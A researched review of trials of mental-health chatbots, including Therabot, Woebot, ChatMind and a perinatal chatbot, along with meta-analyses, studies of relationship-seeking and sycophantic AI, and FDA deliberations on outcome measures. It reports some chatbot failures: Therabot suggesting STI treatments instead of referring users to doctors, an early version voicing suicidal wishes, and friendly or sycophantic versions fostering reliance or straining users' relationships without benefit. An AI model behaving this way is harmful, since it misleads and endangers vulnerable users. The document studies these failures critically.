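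Developers of support agents have an advantage over researchers who study human therapists, because they can randomize a single behaviour. They could have an agent ask about last week's plan at the start of a randomly chosen half of its conversations, then compare the users' later PHQ-9 scores. Detecting small effects takes so many users that developers could test few behaviours this way, and records like those of Ewbank and colleagues would be most useful for choosing which ones to test.

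## The Therabot trial and its outcome measures

A randomized trial can test a whole support agent as well as a single behavior. In 2024, researchers at Dartmouth College ran a randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on a language model, with the PHQ-9 as a main outcome. It was the first randomized trial of a generative chatbot made to treat mental health problems. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025.

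The questionnaires seem to have played no part in Therabot's training, which Jacobson described in *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an episode of the podcast What's Your Problem? The team trained an early version on online peer-support forums. When a tester typed that they were depressed, it replied that it could hardly get out of bed and wanted its life to be over. The team trained the next version on videos used to train therapists. It often answered "mm hmm", soon traced the user's problems to their parents, and gave an acceptable reply about one time in ten. The team then wrote its own dialogues from treatment manuals, including both the patient's lines and the ideal answers, and a second person reviewed each one. About a hundred people spent more than 100,000 hours on the project.

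Heinz told Valley News (2026) that Therabot is optimized for measures of wellbeing and never for engagement for its own sake. This probably describes the team's aim rather than a training reward, because the model learned by imitating written dialogues. Heinz also said that the team has never trained on participants' conversations, so the PHQ-9 was used only as a test.

### Participants, treatment and supervision

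The team recruited American adults through advertisements on Meta, screened 1,707 people and enrolled 210. The trial's registration, reproduced by the website Syfrah (2023), required them to meet the criteria for depression, anxiety or disordered eating on three self-report questionnaires. It excluded people with bipolar disorder, active psychosis or active suicidality.

By questionnaire cut-offs, 142 participants had depression, 116 had generalized anxiety and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder, with many in more than one group. These cut-offs are not diagnoses, but Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), described the participants as diagnosed with depression, generalized anxiety or an eating disorder. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that the eating-disorder group was at high risk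 without having an established disorder.

The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist, whose members got the chatbot only after the trial. For four weeks, the app prompted the Therabot group daily to start a conversation. They could then keep using it for another four weeks without prompts. Both groups filled in questionnaires at the start, after four weeks and after eight. Only seven people dropped out, so the trial largely avoids the Ash study's problem of missing questionnaires. About 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment.

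Staff read Therabot's messages after it had sent them. Jacobson told What's Your Problem? that for the first half of the trial he monitored every message, usually within about an hour. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, according to *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, which built Therabot. Some corrections concerned medical advice. Several users had described symptoms of sexually transmitted infections, and Therabot had suggested treatments instead of sending them to a doctor.

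These 28 contacts can't plausibly explain the fall in depression scores, since each would have had to lower someone's PHQ-9 score by about 13 points to produce the whole difference between the groups. They matter much more for safety, because the trial tested a supervised chatbot. An unsupervised version could fail someone in a crisis even if its average benefit were the same.

### Results on each questionnaire

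The trial measured anxiety with the GAD-Q-IV rather than the GAD-7. The GAD-Q-IV is a questionnaire designed to identify generalized anxiety disorder. Weight concerns were measured on a 0-to-100 subscale of an eating-disorder screen. The table shows the average change since the start of the trial, as reported by David Gratzer in his newsletter on psychiatric research.

| Outcome | Time | Therabot | Waitlist | Difference |
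|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 |
| | 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 |
| Anxiety (GAD-Q-IV) | 4 weeks | −2.32 | −0.13 | 2.19 |
| | 8 weeks | −3.18 | −1.11 | 2.07 |
| Weight concerns (Weight Concerns Scale) | 4 weeks | −9.83 | −1.66 | 8.17 |
| | 8 weeks | −10.23 | −3.70 | 6.53 |

All six differences favour Therabot and are statistically significant. The National Elf Service reports effect sizes for anxiety of 0.84 at four weeks (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.79 at eight (0.32 to 1.26). For weight concerns they were 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) and 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18). The last interval ranges from almost no benefit to a very large one.

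Heinz and colleagues' effect sizes for depression are between 0.85 and 0.90, which would usually count as large. They imply a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, but the changes in PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of about 6, which would give effect sizes of only about 0.6. The 4.1 points may be the standard deviation of scores at the start of the trial, which the entry cut-off would have reduced. Neither calculation is wrong, but the first gives effect sizes almost 50% larger, so PHQ-9 points are a safer guide to the benefit.

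The Therabot group's scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points at four weeks, more than the usual 5-point threshold for a change that matters. The 3.5-point difference from the waitlist is below that threshold, but it is about twice the 1.7-point drop that Kounali and colleagues' patients with moderate symptoms tended to notice, and close to Bauer-Staeb and colleagues' average of 3.7. If the 142 people with depression were split evenly between the groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly 1.5 to 5.5 points.

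The 5-point threshold applies to one person's change, so the share of people who reached it is a more useful measure. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 57% of Therabot users and 35% of the waitlist would have improved by at least 5 points after four weeks, a difference of about 22 people in every 100. This is a substantial benefit if the scores accurately reflect people's symptoms.

The percentages in news coverage make Therabot's effect look larger because they don't subtract the improvement people would have made without it. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in eating concerns, all measured within the Therabot group. Depressive symptoms in the waitlist group fell 43% as much as in the Therabot group by four weeks and 53% as much by eight. If both groups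 started at the same level, about 22 to 27 of the 51 percentage points would have come without the chatbot.

The anxiety results are harder to interpret because the GAD-Q-IV has no accepted threshold for a meaningful change, and its points can't be compared with those of the GAD-7. Its standard wording also covers worry over the past six months, a period poorly suited to measuring a four-week treatment. This might explain why the waitlist group's anxiety score hardly changed in the first month while its depression score fell by 2.6 points.

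### Alliance scores and hours of use

Therabot users gave it an average score of 3.59 (SD 1.27) on the Working Alliance Inventory. If they answered on the WAI-SR's usual five-point scale, that would be about 43 out of 60, slightly below Ash's 44.8 after two weeks. Heinz and colleagues consider the score comparable to those of patients in outpatient psychotherapy. Participants also rated Therabot 4.9 out of 7 for similarity to a real therapist and 6.4 for ease of use.

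People on the waitlist had no chatbot to rate, so the ratings are compared with those of patients in other studies, who were rating a person. The ratings show that users liked working with Therabot, but the claim that the relationship is equivalent rests on a comparison that was not randomized. Jacobson was surprised by the strength of the bond and by how many users wrote just to check in. He thinks a bond is necessary for the treatment to work. Heinz told Valley News that some users were disappointed when the trial ended, and that the team now builds a formal hand-off into the end of each study.

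The people who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages on 24 days and spent 6.18 hours with it, about as long as eight 45-minute sessions. These figures must include time after the four-week treatment, because the heaviest user was active on 60 days, although the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health gives them as figures for the treatment itself. With two follow-up forms per person, the trial produced about one PHQ-9 score for every 130 messages, a rate not much higher than the Ash study's.

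### What the comparison with a waitlist can support

Unlike the Ash study, the Therabot trial can separate the chatbot's effect from natural recovery, because people on the waitlist had the same chance of recovering on their own. The groups still differed in other ways.

| Possible reason for a lower score | Therabot group | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|
| Natural recovery and regression to the mean | Yes | Yes |
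| Filling in questionnaires every four weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Daily prompts to talk about how they felt | Yes | No |
| About six hours spent on their own problems | Yes | No |
| Expecting the treatment to help | Yes | No |
| Wanting to give a good report of the chatbot | Yes | No |
| Therabot's therapeutic techniques | Yes | No |

The trial estimates the combined effect of everything in the last five rows, but doesn't show how much each contributed to the 3.5 points. A program that sent a friendly question every day and replied only with sympathy might have achieved much of the same result, or very little of it.

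Patients' desire to give a good report is the most troublesome for anyone who relies on questionnaires, because it can change the score even when the depression stays the same. The trial's registration lists the outcome assessor as masked, meaning unaware of which treatment a patient received, but the patients filled in the questionnaires themselves and knew which group they were in. A user who liked Therabot might mark tiredness and poor concentration as "several days" instead of "more than half the days". Those two answers would lower the total by 2 points, more than half of the difference between the groups. Participants had also agreed to let researchers read their conversations, which may have made some of them less willing to disappoint the team.

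The waitlist group's scores could be biased too. People in this group knew help was coming later, and some may have put off looking for it elsewhere. Their scores would then have improved less than if they had never joined the trial, making Therabot look better by comparison.

A trained interviewer who did not know each patient's group could have reduced the problem of generous answers but not eliminated it, since the interviewer would still depend on what patients said about their sleep and mood. An interviewer also could not have separated the effects of Therabot's techniques from those of attention and expectation, which would require a different control group.

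The psychiatrist John Torous of Harvard made this objection in Gratzer's newsletter, writing that almost any digital program will beat a waitlist. In various studies, he noted, simple controls such as a mood tracker, a countdown timer or the game Tetris had done as well as digital mental health programs. With thousands of free apps and chatbots available, he argued, the comparison with a waitlist "makes it impossible to judge effectiveness". That goes a little too far, because the trial is good evidence that people offered Therabot report fewer symptoms than people offered nothing for two months. But Torous is right that the trial can't show whether Therabot's years of specialist writing gave it any advantage over an ordinary chatbot. He also praised Heinz and colleagues for being clear about their aims.

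Linda Michaels, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, raised a similar point in a letter to the editor in MindSite News, *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*. She wrote that people usually benefit from expressing their problems, even if they talk to a pet or write in a journal. She also objected that Therabot's developers had tested their own product, and that symptom scales miss what many people want from therapy, such as understanding themselves or improving their relationships. An active control would not address this last objection, because a trial can show effects only on the outcomes it measures.

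The problem may be worse for language models than for older programs. *Are LLM-based Chatbot Interventions Properly Controlled?*, a plan by Druart, Faria and colleagues for a review of chatbot trials, notes that a responsive and seemingly empathic chatbot can by itself raise engagement and expectations. A trial that compares such a chatbot with a leaflet or with nothing counts those effects as part of the treatment.

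### Why a first trial might still use a waitlist

When the podcast's host asked why the team had not compared Therabot with therapists, Jacobson said that a first trial should establish whether the treatment works better than no treatment. Many people who need a therapist don't have one, so their realistic alternative is nothing. A waitlist also lets everyone in the trial have the treatment eventually. And if a chatbot does no better than a waitlist, nobody needs to pay for a larger and more demanding trial.

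This is a good case for starting with a waitlist, though "nothing" describes the alternative less accurately now that so many people already talk to general-purpose chatbots. According to the National Elf Service, the team tried to plan for staff to have equal contact with both groups, which removes one possible difference between them. It also called for active controls in later research.

The trial is weaker evidence about how Therabot compares with human therapy. Jacobson said that symptoms fell about as much as in trials of cognitive behavioural therapy with expert therapists. But those trials enrolled different people, and many compared therapy with a stronger control than a waitlist. A treatment looks better against a weak control than a strong one, so similar effect sizes from separate trials are little evidence that two treatments are equally good.

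### The first Woebot trial

The first randomized trial of a mental health chatbot, in 2017, tested Woebot, which delivered CBT exercises by following decision trees written by its designers rather than generating its own replies. According to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, college students who used Woebot for two weeks had a larger fall in PHQ-9 scores than students who received only information to read, with an effect size of about 0.44. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

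An information-only control is slightly better than a waitlist because its members receive something that might help. But it doesn't match the chatbot for attention or novelty, and students could easily tell which group had the more interesting product. The trial was also so short that the final PHQ-9 covered exactly the treatment period, including the first days, before Woebot could have done much.

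Woebot's effect was smaller than the one Heinz and colleagues reported for Therabot. However, Therabot's users had more severe symptoms and were treated for twice as long, and its control group received less than Woebot's. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the comparison doesn't show that generative chatbots work better.

### Since the trial

By July 2026 Therabot was in beta testing, and Dartmouth reported that several trials in different clinical settings were finishing or about to start, but gave no results. That month, Jacobson published an essay on the work in *Science* as a finalist for a research prize. He wrote that Therabot could bring about "a regime change in the field", according to the Geisel School of Medicine. In August, Heinz told Valley News that the chatbot was available only in approved studies and that he couldn't say when, or whether, it would reach the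 market.

In April 2025 Jacobson said that the next trial would compare Therabot directly with human therapists, and that he already believed Therabot was not inferior. The team was still applying for funding at the time, and it is unclear from Dartmouth's 2026 account whether that trial is among those under way. To rule out a disadvantage of 2 points on the PHQ-9, with a standard deviation of 6 and 80% power, the researchers would need about 140 people with depression in each group, roughly twice as many as in the first trial. Other researchers have used stronger controls than a waitlist. For example, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) included a group that used ChatGPT.

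The team's financial position has also changed. When Jacobson gave the podcast interview, Therabot was a university project, though he was considering both non-profit and commercial ways to distribute it. He and Heinz have since founded a company, Therabot Labs. Dartmouth News' *Brian Pogue and Nick Jacobson to Receive Innovation Awards* (2026) reports that Jacobson has worked with the university to license the technology and secure funding for the company. Michaels's objection to developers testing their own product will therefore apply more strongly to the next trials than to the first, unless outside researchers run them or at least collect the outcomes.

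## Trials that compare chatbots with other chatbots

PHQ-9 scores distinguished Therabot users from people on a waitlist, but developers usually face the harder choice between two versions of an agent, both of which may reply sensibly. A questionnaire helps them choose between the versions, or train on the difference, only if the better version gets better scores. Three recent trials compared chatbots with each other. A fourth compared a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers with children's books and found no benefit after a year.

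Comparing chatbots can also remove a weakness of the Therabot trial. Two versions of a chatbot can look the same to their users, so any wish to give a good report affects both groups about equally.

### Symptom scores

Kuta and colleagues tested ChatMind, an app that uses a language model to deliver solution-focused therapy, a brief method in which the client names a goal and looks for a small step towards it. They recruited 185 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment, of whom 147 completed the first questionnaires. For three weeks, 44 people used ChatMind, 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 had no chatbot. Participants in both chatbot groups were meant to complete nine sessions.

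PHQ-9 scores improved by 2.7 points more with ChatMind, and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT, than with no chatbot. The improvement with ChatMind was 0.2 points larger than with ChatGPT, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 points larger to 2.2 points smaller.

The trial was too imprecise to show that a specialised therapy chatbot is no better than ChatGPT. The interval runs from ChatMind having almost no benefit to it having twice ChatGPT's benefit. Judging by the interval's width, the difference between the chatbots would have had to be at least about 3.4 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is more than either chatbot's advantage over no chatbot. Kuta and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and say that detecting small differences was not its purpose.

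Even the advantage over no chatbot is uncertain. The researchers planned one-sided tests, which look only for improvement. With two-sided tests, the ChatMind result would not have remained significant after their correction for multiple tests. Participants knew which group they were in, and some came from a well-being app owned by ChatMind's parent company. According to the paper's text, 92 people completed the final questionnaires, but its table of participants lists 76 of the 147 as dropouts, which would leave 71. People who liked AI at the start were more likely to stay, which may have made both chatbots look more effective than they were.

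Neither chatbot differed significantly from no chatbot on a second depression questionnaire, the Overall Depression Severity and Impairment Scale (ODSIS), which covers how much depression interferes with daily life. A developer would therefore have drawn different conclusions from the same participants depending on which depression scale they used, although chance could explain the discrepancy.

*Anna vs. Judith* (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026) compared two therapies delivered by the same language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One assistant used cognitive behavioural therapy, and the other used psychodynamic therapy, which focuses on feelings a person avoids and patterns that recur in their relationships. The researchers randomly assigned 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety to one of the assistants or to a waitlist, with 34 in each group. They did not tell the chatbot users which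 therapy they were receiving.

The main outcome was the Social Phobia Inventory, a 17-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 68. After four weeks, scores had not fallen significantly more with either chatbot than on the waitlist. The average drops were 9.6 points with the psychodynamic assistant, 8.8 with the cognitive behavioural one and 6.6 on the waitlist.

A month later, the psychodynamic group scored 7.9 points lower than the waitlist, with an interval from 0.4 to 15.4. This was the only significant difference in average scores between groups. It is weak evidence because the psychodynamic group had already scored 2.3 points lower at the start, and only 20 of its 34 members returned the last form, compared with 31 on the waitlist.

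The psychodynamic group also scored 3.1 points lower than the cognitive behavioural group after four weeks, but it had already scored 2.2 points lower before treatment began. The trial could reliably detect a difference between the assistants only if it was at least about 9.5 points, which is roughly how much either group improved in total.

Hlynsson and colleagues had expected the two therapies to do about equally well, because they usually do when people deliver them over the internet. They may be right, but a scale that could not detect a difference between the assistants would have produced the same result. A trial can check for this by including a treatment that should do worse, such as Kuta and colleagues' group without a chatbot. The PHQ-9 did show a difference of about 2.5 points in that trial. In the social anxiety trial, the main scale did not show a clear difference even between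 the waitlist and the treated groups at the end of treatment.

Questionnaires can distinguish between two active treatments when the difference is large enough. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that distressed university students who used a conversational AI platform had lower anxiety scores after 12 weeks than students in face-to-face group therapy. A program and a human-led group differ far more than two versions of one agent do.

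### A year-long trial with no average benefit

The perinatal trial, published in *JAMA Network Open*, is much more precise. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) gives its main results. The researchers enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minorities in the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got access to a generative chatbot about maternal health, and half got a children's book every month.

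After 12 months, the chatbot group's PHQ-9 scores were 0.23 points lower than the book group's (95% confidence interval 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher), and their GAD-7 scores were 0.10 points higher (0.77 lower to 0.96 higher). Both intervals exclude differences as large as the small changes that Kounali and colleagues' patients tended to notice, which were 1.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 1.5 on the GAD-7. This is good evidence that access to the chatbot made no important difference to the average participant's symptoms a year later. The groups also did not differ significantly in emergency visits, postpartum check-ups, use of effective contraception or hours of sleep.

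The trial provides less evidence about therapy chatbots than the headlines suggest. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers* describes a 2023 pilot whose design closely matches the trial's. The pilot also recruited women of colour and gave the control group monthly children's books, so the chatbot in the trial was probably Rosie or a later version of it. Rosie answered questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development, and was not designed to treat depression.

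Participants also joined because they were pregnant or had a baby, not because they were depressed. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) says that about one in eight women have depressive symptoms in this period. If the chatbot had lowered PHQ-9 scores by 3.5 points in that eighth, as Therabot did against a waitlist, and had no effect on anyone else, the average difference would be 3.5 / 8 = 0.44 points, well inside the trial's interval. The trial therefore can't rule out a substantial benefit for the minority who were depressed. A benefit in the first few months could also have faded before the last form.

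Heavier users of the chatbot slept longer but were also more anxious. As with the heavy users of Ash who were not improving, anxious people may have asked more questions.

### Alliance and satisfaction scores

In October 2023, the makers of Woebot compared its usual rule-based design with a version that used a language model in parts of the conversation. *Safety and User Experience* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 81 adults to the language-model version and 79 to the rule-based one for two weeks. Both versions offered the same limited set of exercises, such as challenging negative thoughts and writing down things to be grateful for.

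The blinding seems to have worked. In the generative group, 66% of participants correctly identified their version, compared with 34% in the rule-based group. If participants had only two answers to choose from, about two thirds of each group believed they had the generative version.

The generative version was clearly better at summarizing users' problems. After a user described a problem, Woebot summarized it and asked whether the summary was right. Users confirmed the generative version's summary 98% of the time and the rule-based version's 69% of the time. But at the end of the trial, both groups gave Woebot an average of 3.9 out of 5 on the bond items of the WAI-SR. Satisfaction was also similar, at 23.5 for the generative version and 24.0 for the rule-based one on a scale from 8 to 32.

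One explanation is that misunderstandings were rare. The rule-based version got 80 summaries wrong among 79 users, about one per person in two weeks, and people may forgive software for that. Another is that the bond items are too coarse to detect their effect. Campellone and colleagues reported no symptom scores, so it is unclear whether better summaries helped anyone recover. They did not plan the trial to be large enough for statistical comparisons, and its language model, text-davinci-003, is now several generations old.

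Alliance ratings were also similar for the two social anxiety assistants. Users rated them every week on a six-item questionnaire with a maximum score of 30. After four weeks, the average was 25.1 for the psychodynamic assistant and 24.2 for the cognitive behavioural one.

Scores from unrelated studies are also close together. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of earlier reviews, gives an average WAI-SR score of 3.36 out of 5 for chatbots overall and 3.80 for the bond items. Therabot and Ash scored less than 0.4 points above that overall average. Users' ratings of one chatbot typically have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so a developer would need many users to detect such small gaps.

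### Which outcomes separated the groups

The table shows the difference between the first and second treatment in each row. On symptom scales, a negative number means a better result for the first treatment. The intervals for the comparisons between the two Woebot versions and between the social anxiety assistants are estimates from the published averages and test results.

| Comparison | Outcome | Difference (95% interval) | Separated? |
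|---|---|---|---|
| ChatMind and no chatbot, 3 weeks | PHQ-9 | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.6) | Yes |
| | GAD-7 | −2.0 (−4.4 to 0.4) | Too small to tell |
| | ODSIS | −1.1 (−2.9 to 0.7) | Too small to tell |
| | WHO-5 well-being index | 0.6 (−1.4 to 2.6) | Too small to tell |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT, 3 weeks | PHQ-9 | −0.2 (−2.6 to 2.2) | Too small to tell |
| | GAD-7 | −0.6 (−2.8 to 1.7) | Too small to tell |
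| | ODSIS | −0.6 (−2.3 to 1.1) | Too small to tell |
| | WHO-5 well-being index | −0.4 (−2.3 to 1.5) | Too small to tell |
| Psychodynamic and cognitive behavioural assistants, 4 weeks | Social Phobia Inventory | −3.1 (−9.8 to 3.5) | Too small to tell |
| Psychodynamic assistant and waitlist, 4 weeks | Social Phobia Inventory | −5.3 (−12.7 to 2.2) | Too small to tell |
| The same, 1 month later | Social Phobia Inventory | −7.9 (−15.4 to −0.4) | Yes, barely |
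| Generative and rule-based Woebot, 2 weeks | WAI-SR bond | 0.0 (−0.4 to 0.4) | No, but a small difference is possible |
| | Satisfaction | −0.5 (−2.5 to 1.5) | No, but a small difference is possible |
| | Summaries that users confirmed | 98% and 69% | Yes |
| Perinatal chatbot and books, 12 months | PHQ-9 | −0.2 (−1.1 to 0.6) | No important average difference |
| | GAD-7 | 0.1 (−0.8 to 1.0) | No important average difference |

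Only the five rows marked "yes" or "no important difference" answer the developer's question. No trial found a difference between chatbots on a symptom scale, but none was large enough to be expected to. By the calculation for Ash, detecting a 1-point difference on the PHQ-9 requires at least 390 completed forms per version, and the largest chatbot group in these trials had 60 people with a symptom score.

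### Pooled results

Meta-analysis, which combines the results of many trials, can detect effects that single trials miss. A review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* covered 20 randomized trials of generative chatbots. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 30 November 2026) reports that the average effect on depression was 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41), or about 1.3 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 6 points. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31), which could be due to chance.

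The depression result is fragile. The trials' results varied more than chance would explain, and when the reviewers used a method that accounts more fully for this variation, the interval widened to between −0.04 and 0.46. They rated 14 of the 20 trials at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. Few trials followed people for more than three months.

Other recent reviews used different sets of trials. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* covered trials in university students and separated them by type of control group. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarised an older analysis of 32 trials. That analysis searched for studies only up to May 2022, before ChatGPT was released. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (2023)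 pooled 15 trials. In the table, positive numbers mean the chatbot did better.

| Trials | Control groups | Effect on depression (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational agents, search to May 2023 | Various | 0.64 |
| Chatbots of all kinds, search to May 2022 | 9 active, 8 information, 1 attention, 13 passive | 0.29 (0.20 to 0.38) |
| University students, 3 comparisons | Inactive or low-intensity | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) |
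| University students, 2 comparisons | Another conversational program | −0.17 (−0.91 to 0.58) |
| Generative chatbots, 20 trials | Active and inactive | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) |

The reviews differ in their participants and control groups, so the generative chatbots' smaller average effect doesn't show that they are worse than older chatbots. The two rows for students illustrate how much the control group may matter. Chatbots did clearly better than inactive or low-intensity controls, but the two comparisons with other conversational programs are too few to show which works better, and their interval runs from a large disadvantage for chatbots to a moderate advantage.

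Blinding is a common weakness. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* notes that participants can easily tell when they are using a chatbot. It pooled ten trials and found a small effect on depression and none on anxiety.

The review of generative chatbots also found that they engaged users more and seemed more empathic than rule-based programs, but had no advantage in alliance over other active conversational programs. Yesil warns that health systems may pay for expensive language models when simpler programs work equally well. This is a sensible warning to buyers, but the lack of a demonstrated difference doesn't establish that the simpler programs are equally good.

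### Whether pleasant conversations lead to better scores

A developer could replace slow questionnaires with quick ratings if people who enjoyed a conversation more also became healthier. Two research groups with members at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, ran large trials relevant to this, though with members of the public rather than patients.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much a chatbot tried to befriend its users. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a language model's behaviour in a chosen direction when added to its internal calculations:

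$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal representation of the text, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. With $\lambda = 1$, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the relationship. With $\lambda = -1$, its replies were cold and formal. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B this way and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to them. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional topics or about British politics.

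After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100, and each week they answered questions about their attachment to it. The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one.

| Rating | Advantage of relationship-seeking versions, in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | 11 |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 |
| Likeable, average over the month | 5.4 |
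| Helpful, average over the month | 0.2 |
| Feeling understood and connected, average over the month | 10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended, average over the month | 6.0 |

Users soon got used to the friendly versions and grew to like the cold ones more, so nearly two thirds of the initial advantage in engagement disappeared. A developer who chose a version by first impressions would have greatly overestimated how much people would prefer it a month later. Users never found the friendly versions more helpful, and they gave moderately friendly versions the highest ratings for appeal.

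Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for participants' mental and social well-being. In the researchers' second trial, 1,506 other people talked to the chatbot only once and answered the final questions a month later. The versions' ratings differed from the first day, but the more engaging versions did not improve users' lives overall.

The findings on emotional conversations are the most relevant to support agents. In the first session, people who discussed personal topics liked the chatbot 3.9 points more than those who discussed politics. Over the month, they rated it 4.3 points less helpful but scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, which included wanting to take problems to it between sessions. The gap in reliance grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the last. A reward based on users' desire to come back would have favoured these conversations even though users found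 them less helpful.

The participants were ordinary adults, most of whom probably had less room to improve than someone who is depressed. They also had brief chats about a set topic rather than a course of therapy. The trial is strong evidence that people can like a chatbot without benefiting from it, but weak evidence about how often that happens in treatment.

Lennart Luettgau, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported a similar split for advice in November 2025. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises their finding that people said they had followed an AI's advice after talking with it for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships. According to the title of the 2025 paper, as listed in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), the advice did not improve their well-being. Following the advice was not enough to show benefit here, though it might have seemed a better early sign than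 a high rating because it requires more trust.

Flattery may even do harm outside the conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which they were considering or had done something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Over time, the sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. A rating taken at the end of each chat would not measure this effect on the user's life with other people.

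Ratings may still be related to recovery among the users of a single agent. Alliance explained about 9% of the variance in Ash users' later PHQ-9 scores. ReachMD reports that in the student trial, alliance with the AI platform was associated with greater use and indirectly with improvement. Hlynsson and colleagues found a similar tendency for social anxiety, but with only 38 people it could easily be chance. However, *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* found that use and alliance diverged among users of the chatbot Clare, though few people completed that study.

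A link between ratings and improvement among one agent's users doesn't show that a better-liked agent works better. Suppose agent A's users rate it 8 out of 10 on average and agent B's users rate it 6. In both groups, PHQ-9 scores fall by 4 points on average, and by 1 point more for each point that a user's rating is above the average for their agent. Someone who gives A a 9 improves by 5 points, as does someone who gives B a 7. Ratings predict improvement perfectly within each group, but switching everyone from B to A would raise their average rating by 2 points without changing their average improvement.

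To learn whether they can use ratings to choose between agents, researchers would need many pairs of versions with both early ratings and later symptom scores. Each pair would count as one observation, however many users it had. Netflix used 200 experiments to check its own early signals. The three head-to-head trials provide only three pairs, and one of them, the two Woebots, has no symptom scores.

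## What regulators and clinicians accept as evidence

A developer comparing two versions of a support agent can choose its own measure. To sell an agent in the United States as a treatment for depression, the developer has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software. On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, what evidence to expect for mental health devices built on generative AI.

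FDA had little experience to draw on. Its background paper for the meeting, the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), reports that the agency had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health. The agency had also authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices without AI.

Many support agents never face this test, because the rules depend on what the maker intends the product to do. Hull, the lead author of the Ash study, told the committee that Ash is a low-risk wellness product and shouldn't face heavy new regulation, although the study's title included the words "Reduces Depression". Reason (2025) argued that chatbots that don't claim to treat a condition clearly fall outside the FDA's device rules. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) objects that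 people regularly use language models as mental health tools, whatever the label. Both can be right, since Reason is describing what makers claim and Data & Society what users do. But a company can then avoid the FDA's standard of evidence by claiming less for its product.

### The chatbot put to the committee

FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical product that the committee discussed. The product is a prescription language model that imitates a conversation with a human therapist, and it is meant for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. In the example, a doctor prescribes it to a patient with major depression who has become tearful under growing stress. The patient has always refused therapy but is willing to try software, and uses it alone at home.

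The FDA then made the scenario harder in steps. It asked about selling the device without a prescription to people with a diagnosis, letting it diagnose and treat depression by itself, and extending it to other conditions related to sadness. It also asked about patients aged 21 and under.

Members saw benefits in the prescription version, mainly faster access to help, but were much less comfortable with the other versions. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist at Baylor College of Medicine, would have considered sales without a prescription only for mild depression, with a PHQ-9 score below 10, but he doubted that a self-report could guarantee that the depression was mild. Here the PHQ-9 would determine who could buy the product, not measure whether they improved. People who want the product have a reason to understate their symptoms, and nobody would be there to ask about their answers.

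### Control groups and follow-up

Pamela Scott of the FDA told the committee that trials of psychiatric devices are usually double-blind and placebo-controlled because many patients improve on a placebo. In its background paper, the FDA calls for a control that matches the device in everything except its therapeutic element.

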